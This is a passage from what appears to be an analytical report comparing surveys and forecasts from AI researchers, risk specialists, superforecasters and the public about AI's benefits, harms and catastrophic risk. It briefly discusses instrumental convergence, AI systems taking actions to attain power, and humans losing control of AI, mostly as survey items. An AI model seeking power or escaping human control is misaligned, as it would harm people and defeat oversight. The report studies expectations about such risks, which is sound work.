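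In a 2025 survey, Field asked researchers directly what they knew about the safety literature, and the results support this suspicion. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 usable replies, a response rate of about 10%. Respondents needed either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper, so "expert" covers some fairly junior people. Most of those invited had written conference papers.

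Among these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but far fewer knew the arguments for such concern. Field reports that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the central ideas in the literature on these risks. That figure is hard to reconcile with Field's more detailed breakdown, in which about 37% knew more than the name, but on either figure most experts didn't know the idea. With only 111 replies, the 21% would have a margin of error of about eight points even if the sample had been random.

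Researchers who don't know a term may still accept the idea behind it. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. After reading it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. It seems that many researchers will accept a worry of this kind once someone explains it, without changing what they work on.

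Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Only "take actions to attain power" got a median answer below an even chance. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour. The respondents may have found that argument weak, or they may never have encountered it. Field's figures make the second explanation plausible for many of them, but this is an inference because the two surveys had different respondents.

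Researchers' worries also vary with how far they expect the technology to advance. In the London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Part of the disagreement about danger is about capability, because someone who thinks that machines will never become very capable has no reason to fear that they will take over.

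In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. The question did not specify whose concerns, so respondents may have been thinking of people who fear killer robots from films. If so, they could dismiss those fears and still see a 5% chance of disaster by some other route.

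### Specialists who expect worse

People who work on existential risk give much higher odds. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey connected with a summit on existential security. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was 25%, five times that of the researchers in 2023, and their mean was 34%.

Timing may explain some of this gap, since the specialists answered more than two years later and had seen much stronger models. The two surveys were also worded differently. But selection very likely played a part. A researcher who studies the case for catastrophe and finds it unconvincing will probably keep working on something else and won't be invited to a summit on existential security. Informed sceptics are therefore missing from the specialist sample, while the general samples include many people who never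 studied the case.

The specialists may be right even if there is a selection effect. If the arguments are good, people who understand them will be persuaded and some will move into the field, which produces the same pattern. A single survey of people who chose the field can't separate the two explanations. That would require following researchers who learned the arguments for an unrelated reason, such as a compulsory course, and checking whether their estimates changed.

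The same difficulty applies to a larger study of risk specialists. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community, carried out with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. According to MIT Sloan, they put catastrophic risks far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. The panel's varied backgrounds make it harder to dismiss as one circle of friends, but its members took part as experts on AI risk, so their answers can't stand in for the opinion of the whole field.

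Ordinary researchers' opinions are a poor guide to the detailed argument that humans could lose control of AI, while specialists' opinions don't reliably show how many competent people would accept that argument. The 5% and 25% figures are both some evidence, but their average would describe neither group.

### What may have changed by late 2026

Most of these answers are old by the standards of AI. The 2023 respondents had known ChatGPT for less than a year, and the London survey closed in July 2024. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and because it keeps its questions almost identical, the results would allow a clean comparison. In October 2025 it still described those results as "coming soon", and it seems not to have published them by early December 2026.

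Better models do not necessarily make researchers more afraid. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the latest repetition with published results, respondents expected an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% over the same period, while the median stayed at 5%.

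Researchers' mood seems to have changed since then, though no comparable survey shows this. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it has become very hard to find concrete tasks that colleagues are confident AI won't be able to do in the near future. According to this researcher, academics are still more cautious than futurists about predictions, partly because of the "AI winters", when overpromising gave the field a bad name. Some now say that AI will soon surpass people in every cognitive task, yet they seem to live as before. This is one person's impression, but it supports the suspicion that researchers' stated forecasts may have little connection to their daily worries.

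*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which then does the same. Field reports that researchers at leading companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Neither the interviewees nor the signatories are a sample of the field, so neither source gives a percentage comparable to the earlier figures.

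More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, 35% of respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues preferred slower progress, 39% preferred faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed.

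The questions were probably too different to measure this apparently large shift. The 2023 question was about which speed of overall AI progress would make respondents most optimistic, and the slowest option was "much slower". A researcher could have wanted faster progress in medical AI in 2023 and a halt to the most powerful general models in 2026 without changing their mind. The newer figure also comes through a news report, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole profession. The figure makes a shift towards caution more likely, but the size of that shift is still unknown.

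## What the public and experts answer to the same questions

When AI experts and the public answer identical questions, they disagree widely about how much good AI will do and much less about how much harm it will do. Surveys that ask each group different questions can't establish this, because the wording may account for any difference in the answers.

### Pew's paired survey

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for Pew Research Center. The adults answered in August 2024 and the experts between August and October. Pew drew the experts, who all lived in the United States, from 21 AI conferences. In the table, "highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned, and the forecasts are for the next 20 years.

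| Result | Answer | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide gap | AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| Wide gap | AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| Wide gap | AI will be good for the country | 56% | 17% |
| Wide gap | Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Wide gap | Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
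| Little or no gap | Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Little or no gap | Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no gap | More concerned that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |
| Little or no gap | Want more control over AI in my own life | 57% | 55% |
| Reversal | AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
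| Reversal | AI will mean fewer jobs for lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Reversal | AI will be bad for elections | 61% | 50% |

The results for truck drivers and lawyers are surprising because the public is gloomier than the experts about jobs overall, with 64% of the public expecting fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts. For truck drivers, the likely reason is that experts thought more highly of the technology. Among experts, 51% said that AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of the public. An expert can also expect truck drivers to lose their jobs but other work to replace those jobs, and 19% of experts expected AI to increase the total number of jobs, compared with 5% of the public.

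The public and experts disagree about some dangers. In Pew's survey, 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to "cause major harm to humans", while 18% of the public and 46% of experts thought this unlikely. Pew didn't define major harm, so respondents could have had anything from mass unemployment to extinction in mind. When surveys ask for the probability of a specific disaster, experts often give higher figures than the public.

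### Benefits and harms

Pew also asked both groups whether AI's effect would be positive or negative in ten areas, including medical care, schools, the economy and the news. The groups differed more over benefits than over harms. Averaged over the ten areas, the share expecting a positive effect was about 26 points higher among experts than among the public, while the share expecting a negative effect was only 6 or 7 points higher among the public. For medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected a positive effect, while 4% of experts and 19% of the public expected a negative one.

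Part of this contrast comes from people who answered "not sure". Between 13% and 30% of the public did so, depending on the area, and experts did so much less often. These answers lower both the public's positive share and its negative share, which widens the gap with experts on positive effects and narrows the gap on negative ones. Leaving out unsure respondents in both groups changes the average gaps to about 23 points on positive effects and 14 on negative ones. The groups still differ more over benefits than harms, but the difference between the two gaps is about half as large as in the published percentages.

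British results are similar. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers lists of good and bad effects from a 2023 public poll by the Office for National Statistics, Britain's official statistics agency. The public and the researchers most often picked the same three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact. But 36% of the British public thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

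The Imagining the Digital Future Center's American study, *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, also found that the public and experts shared a leading concern, with both most often expecting AI to do more harm than good to privacy by 2040. The experts were not a scientific sample.

A shared ranking is limited evidence that two groups agree, because it doesn't show how many people in each group picked each harm. Both groups can rank cybercrime in their top three even when far more people in one of them worry about it.

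Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) measured perceived risk and benefit separately in the *Journal of Risk Research*. They sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into five profiles using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues had earlier grouped 2,700 Americans in a similar way. The percentages below come from a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues.

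| Profile | Scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "sceptical" means high risks and low benefits, and "positive" means the reverse, as the labels suggest, then about 62% of the scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public. On this reading, the two groups were almost equally likely to see high risks, at 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public. The largest group of scientists expected both high risks and high benefits.

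### Seventy-one futures

A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), produced a less clear-cut result. It compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, for likelihood within ten years, risk, benefit and overall value. The scenarios ranged from "AI improves our health" to "AI destroys humanity". The figures here are from the preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

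On a scale from −100 to +100, experts rated benefit at 15 on average and the public rated it at −5, a gap of about 20 points. For risk, experts averaged 19 and the public 35, a gap of about 15. The gap was again slightly larger for benefit than for risk.

The difference matters more for people's overall verdict on AI. Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts each person's overall rating from that person's ratings of risk and benefit. With all ratings converted to a scale from −1 to +1, the equation for the public is:

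value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

With the public's average ratings of risk and benefit, the equation gives a value of about −0.20, which matches the observed average. If the public kept this equation but adopted the experts' average ratings, the value would be almost exactly zero, an improvement of 20 points on the original scale. About 14 of those points would come from seeing more benefit and fewer than 6 from seeing less risk.

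Brauner and colleagues put more emphasis on another finding, that experts give risk less weight. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk in the experts' overall ratings and about twice as much in the public's. But this difference can't explain why the public is more negative. If the public kept its own weights but shared the experts' ratings, it would value AI slightly more highly than the experts do, because the experts' average was −4. The difference in weight also nearly disappears when the analysis compares the 71 scenarios instead of the people.

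None of this proves that a more useful AI would win people over. People may call AI useless and dangerous because they already dislike it, and the equation would look the same.

Experts considered it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and the two groups rated the risk about the same. But the public gave this future an overall value of −34, while the experts gave it +3. Experts also leaned towards expecting AI to create many jobs, which the public thought unlikely. Much of the disagreement about work, at least in this study, was therefore about what would follow the job losses.

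These averages are rough. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any one scenario, and an expert average could easily be off by 20 points or more. The 36-point gap in how the groups valued job destruction is probably real, but small differences between individual scenarios mean little.

The public's risk ratings have a further problem. On average, the public gave the destruction of humanity a value of −43, far milder than the experts' −81. The preprint's text describes the public as the more negative group, but its table of ratings shows the opposite. Ordinary Germans probably do not mind extinction less than experts do. More likely, they stayed near the middle of the scale whatever the question, which makes terrible things look milder and harmless things look riskier than people really think.

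That habit would make the average risk gap depend on which scenarios were on the list. Experts saw more risk than the public in criminal misuse (78 against 68) and in AI that favours certain groups of people (62 against 38). They saw much less risk than the public in self-driving cars (−11 against 36) and in AI that decides on medical treatment (13 against 46). A list with more scenarios about crime and fewer about cars could have made the experts' average risk rating higher than the public's.

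Experts and the public largely agreed on which of the 71 scenarios were better and which were worse, but the experts were more positive on average. The correlation between the two groups' average values was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the experts' ratings predicted the public's perfectly. Petrova (2026) reported the study for the psychology news site PsyPost under the headline *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, which overstates the difference.

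### Why experts expect more good

Researchers tend to explain the difference between experts' answers and the public's by the fact that experts know more about AI. Experts certainly have more experience of it. In Pew's survey, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and 61% of the experts who had used one found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public. McClain and colleagues also found that 79% of experts thought Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of the public reported doing so. If the experts are right, many people benefit from AI without recognising that they do.

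However, experts worried as much as the public about bias and false information, so ignorance doesn't explain the whole pattern. Experience alone doesn't seem to close the gap between the public and experts either. In the Rutgers and Pew polls, Americans' use of AI tools rose sharply between 2024 and 2026, but their concern hardly changed.

Personal gain is harder to rule out as a reason for the experts' optimism. Experts earn their living from AI, which also raises the demand for their skills, and three-quarters of them expected it to benefit them personally. Optimism was also common at universities, where 55% of experts thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 63% in private firms. Academics may have been self-interested too, because they need grants and their students need jobs. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why experts told Pew that AI will damage elections.

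Some of the public's concern must come from fear for their own income. McClain and colleagues didn't break down the answers by income, so their survey can't show how much. Two other results suggest this fear isn't the main source. In an earlier Pew survey described in Communications of the ACM, 62% of adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers over 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. In the 2024 survey, adults aged 65 and over were among the most concerned about AI in daily life (59%, against 39% of those under 30). Most people in the older group have no job to lose, though they may have been worried about their grandchildren.

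In both groups, men were much more optimistic than women. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. The gap in percentage points was far wider among experts, but in both groups women were a little more than half as likely as men to expect a good result.

Men made up 74% of the expert sample but about half of the adult population, so a small part of the gap between experts and the public is a gap between men and women. If the expert sample had equal numbers of men and women, its figure would fall from 56% to about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%. Even female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public.

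Distrust of AI companies does not seem to explain why experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, because both groups shared it. In Pew's survey, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Distrust was lower among experts in private firms (39%) than among university experts (60%). But university experts were still more than three times as likely as the public to think that AI would be good for the country.

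Trust in the experts may matter more. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025 and found that they viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences. People who believe this have little reason to accept a researcher's assurance that the benefits will come. No paired survey has tested whether trust explains the gap between public and expert answers, because that would require asking experts how much they trust their own profession.

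Different ideas of what counts as good may explain some of the remaining gap between experts and the public. The widest disagreement in Pew's table was about productivity: 74% of experts thought AI was very likely to raise it, compared with 17% of the public. Yet only 22% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI was very likely to make people happier. An expert could expect AI to make the country richer and count that as a good effect, while someone outside the field might expect the same but doubt that much of the wealth would reach them.

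### Samples and dates

Pew did not weight the experts' answers. Only 12% of the experts on its list took part, and 40% of those who did were students. Pew's 3.1-point margin of error for the experts accounts only for chance. If optimists were more likely to reply, the 56% figure is too high, but they would have to have replied at a much higher rate than other experts to produce the 39-point gap with the public.

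The other comparisons have weaker samples. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from 92 countries with the British public, although they found no substantial differences between the British researchers and the others. Brauner and colleagues recruited experts through their own contacts and asked them to pass the invitation on. Eleven of the 119 experts claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, so a word such as "risk" may have meant something slightly different to each group.

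All the data are old for a field that moves this fast. Petrova reports that the German survey took place in early 2023, just after ChatGPT had received heavy news coverage. The profiles by Bao, Calice and Brossard may be older still. Bao defended a doctoral dissertation on the same subject, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. If the profiles draw on the same survey, the scientists were judging a technology that most of the public had never knowingly tried.

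The public's answers in this comparison are probably less out of date than the experts'. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that Americans saw both risks and benefits in October 2025, with trends similar to those of 2022, and answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement have hardly changed since 2023. No published survey has repeated Pew's questions to experts since October 2024. News reports from late 2026 in which researchers favour a slowdown suggest that they may have become more worried, but a researcher can favour a slowdown because both the benefits and the dangers now look larger.

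## The probabilities that experts and the public give

When asked for a probability, AI experts and superforecasters give higher odds of serious harm from AI than the public does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The public's forecast conflicts with polling, because about half of Americans told one pollster that AI was likely to destroy humanity, which would also involve at least 50 deaths.

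### How the expert panel works

The forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute, a research organisation that studies prediction, launched the panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

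Members get five or six questions a month. Each question comes with background figures and rules for deciding what happened, so two people who write "20%" are less likely to mean different things. For a quantity, such as the share of work hours in which people use AI, members usually give a middle estimate and a range. They also write down their reasons. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 90 minutes for superforecasters and 29 for the public.

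The institute grades probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 62% chance. Saying so gives an expected score of 0.62 × 0.38² + 0.38 × 0.62², or about 0.24, while exaggerating to 90% gives about 0.31. In general, a forecaster who believes p but reports q adds (q − p)² to the expected score, so honesty improves the chance of winning one of the institute's accuracy prizes. (Murphy and colleagues concede that large prizes for the top few can still tempt people into extreme answers.)

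This incentive almost disappears for rare disasters. Someone who believes 0.1% but reports 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the penalty for reporting 72% instead of 62%. Few forecasters will live to collect a prize for a prediction about 2100. Answers about catastrophe therefore depend mostly on how careful forecasters choose to be.

Only about 7% of the people on the institute's recruitment lists took part. Of those who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken existential risk seriously. Among the people invited, 14% had such ties. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this difference, and the main results hardly changed. But that check covered the first three surveys, which were about AI's progress and adoption. Ties to effective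 altruism could have a larger effect on answers about mass death.

### Forecasts of harm

The mid-2026 survey ran from 19 May to 10 June. Experts and superforecasters both thought that a major harm event, if one came at all, had an even chance of coming by 2035. For the experts, that implies a roughly 31% chance of such an event by that year. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

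Someone can give such an event a 62% chance and still think that AI will be a great success. Many airliner crashes have killed more than fifty people, and cars and aeroplanes each passed that total long ago. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert gave this far lower probabilities, which depended heavily on how fast AI advances.

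| AI-related catastrophe | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

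These figures suggest less alarm than the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. The panel's definition of catastrophe is much broader than extinction, because it includes events that could leave nine-tenths of people alive, yet the forecasts for 2100 range only from 2% to 10%. The comparison is loose, since disempowerment needn't kill anyone.

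Another group of experts sounds far more worried. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk. But that study counted a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, so an event that killed nobody could qualify. In the panel's survey, a catastrophe meant at least 800 million deaths.

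### How likely is rapid progress?

Turning the table into a single forecast requires the probability of each scenario, which the institute at first misreported. Murphy and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The panel had instead estimated what percentage of its members would choose "rapid" in December 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

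A panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer, 23%, as one who thinks that this split is only slightly more likely than others. Neither answer is a probability of rapid progress, just as a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is not a 55% chance of victory. Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected the wording the same month. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The catastrophe forecasts do not have this problem, because people were asked to suppose that a scenario had come true.

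*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios and did collect probabilities. On average, economists gave a 38.6% probability to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the slow and rapid figures, these probabilities imply a 3% to 7% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. This estimate is rough because it combines one group's probabilities with another group's median forecasts.

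The public usually expects less progress from AI than experts do. In the panel's first three surveys, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. People who expect AI to do less have less reason to expect it to cause a disaster, which probably explains part of the gap between 35% and 62%.

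The study by Karger and colleagues is an exception, because the public gave rapid progress a probability of 18.1%, more than the economists did. The public also spread its probabilities more evenly across the three scenarios. People often do this when they are unsure, so the 18.1% may reflect uncertainty more than a belief in fast progress.

### Why the polls sound more alarmed

In the YouGov poll for Yahoo, 53% of adults considered it likely that AI would destroy humanity. If they all meant a chance above 50%, most people should also give more than 50% to an event that kills 50 people, but the median lay forecast for such an event is 35%. The poll set no deadline, so some respondents may have had the distant future in mind. But few people who are sure that AI will end humanity would expect it to stay fairly harmless until 2050.

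The word "likely" is probably the biggest part of the explanation. People use it for anything from "more likely than not" to "I wouldn't be surprised", and The Argument's poll, which also asked about likelihood, found only 27%. Numbers have a similar problem when the chances are very small. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a survey in which members of the public gave the risk of extinction either as a percentage or as odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower, which is like the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

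The odds version seems to have included examples of very rare events, which may have lowered the answers. Either way, many people evidently have no settled number in mind for the chance of extinction. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters. This is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could turn an expert's 5% into 1 in 1,000. The forecasts of 35% and 62% are less vulnerable to this effect, because people are used to seeing percentages of that size in weather forecasts.

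Poll answers may also express a feeling about AI more than an estimate. The panel offers a good test of this because the same groups have answered both kinds of question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. A month later, superforecasters, the most hopeful group, also gave the highest odds of a major harm event, and the public gave the lowest.

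Some of the public's pessimism concerns losses that would never count as a harm event, because they don't cause deaths that a forecaster could count. For example, two-thirds of both the public and the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The lay panel may also be unusual. Most of its members had already taken part in demanding studies that lasted several weeks. The institute weights their answers to match the population by age, education, party and other traits, but weighting can't add the views of people who would never join such a study. Murphy and colleagues checked whether lay members with better forecasting records expected more or less from AI, and found only weak correlations, between −0.2 and 0.27. This is some evidence that diligence alone doesn't drive the answers, although everyone in the comparison was fairly diligent.

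A better test would ask the same random sample of adults both the poll question and the forecasting question. Until someone does that, the 35% is the better guide to what people expect after thinking about it, while the polls better capture their immediate reactions.

### Who has been right so far

The panel's best-known forecast about mathematics was far too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. In November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, an AI-assisted proof settled another, the Riemann hypothesis. The public had given much the same forecasts, so the experts were no more accurate.

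One surprise can help in choosing between forecasters, though it doesn't discredit one who said 10%, because one in ten such events should happen. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. The proof was at least five times as probable under the first group's forecasts as under the second's, so the first group deserves more trust about AI in mathematics than it did before.

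Some sceptics had argued that current methods could not produce the necessary creative ideas, and the proof is strong evidence against that argument. Others had given low probabilities partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so we can infer little from their forecasts about what they thought AI could do.

Other short-term forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think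 About the Future of AI Research* found that AI's benchmark results had exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations in late 2025.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that asking the same people the same questions repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The panel has done this once, using a scale that rates a technology's effect on society, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the average rating that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed (7.18 to 7.25).

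### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Participants forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, then tried to change one another's minds, with prize money for the most persuasive. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Experts on the subject put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, while superforecasters put it at about 2%.

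Few people changed their minds. One participant blamed the slow comment threads, and another said they had forgotten the details by the time replies arrived. The experts were also a distinctive group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

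| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and experts were more so. Experts may expect faster progress in whatever field they study, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology.

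Educated members of the public did much worse, with an average accuracy that would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is a good but not conclusive reason to trust the 62% and 70% for a major harm event over the public's 35%. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, so the panel's medians deserve more weight than any one expert's number.

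### What accuracy reveals about extinction forecasts

People who were more accurate on the tournament's 38 questions were about as worried about extinction as the rest, and the correlations between accuracy and long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't show that the worried experts are better or worse forecasters than others.

The AI results support one step in the case for worry. AI has repeatedly reached milestones sooner than superforecasters expected, which is some reason to doubt that dangerous AI is a century away. But a forecast of extinction also depends on what very capable systems would do, whether people could stop them, and how governments would respond. Predicting exam scores correctly doesn't show that a forecaster is right about any of these.

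Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gave 10%, and that each spread the risk evenly over the period. The first would give humanity a 99.9% chance of surviving to 2030, and the second 98.9%. Survival until then would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.01, which is hardly any evidence.

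Smaller disasters, such as one that kills 50 people, would be a better test of the experts' estimates. Several years without one should lower those estimates, and an early one would show which routes to disaster are real. But a disaster of that size would be limited evidence about the chance of one that kills 800 million.

### Forecasts about jobs and what to do about them

Karger and colleagues applied the same method to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in the American economy for the five years to 2050.

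| Group | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even with rapid AI progress, economists expected economic growth at rates the United States has seen before, but a larger change in work. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, and an ageing population for most of the rest.

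Polls and forecasts also conflict on jobs. In polls, 71% or more of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In this study, the median member of the public expected only a small decline in the share of people working or seeking work, about as much as ageing alone would cause. People can sincerely give both answers, because "fewer jobs" could mean a loss of ten thousand or ten million.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Better forecasts of the technology would therefore leave much of the argument about jobs unresolved.

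The groups differed more over policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public supported all three.

The public's economic forecasts were close to the economists', so a gloomier view of the future can't explain much of this difference. Economists may think a job guarantee would cost too much or work badly. Members of the public may want one as insurance, just as people insure a house they don't expect to burn down. Someone who could lose their income has more reason to want that insurance than a professor with a permanent post.

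### The Australian comparison

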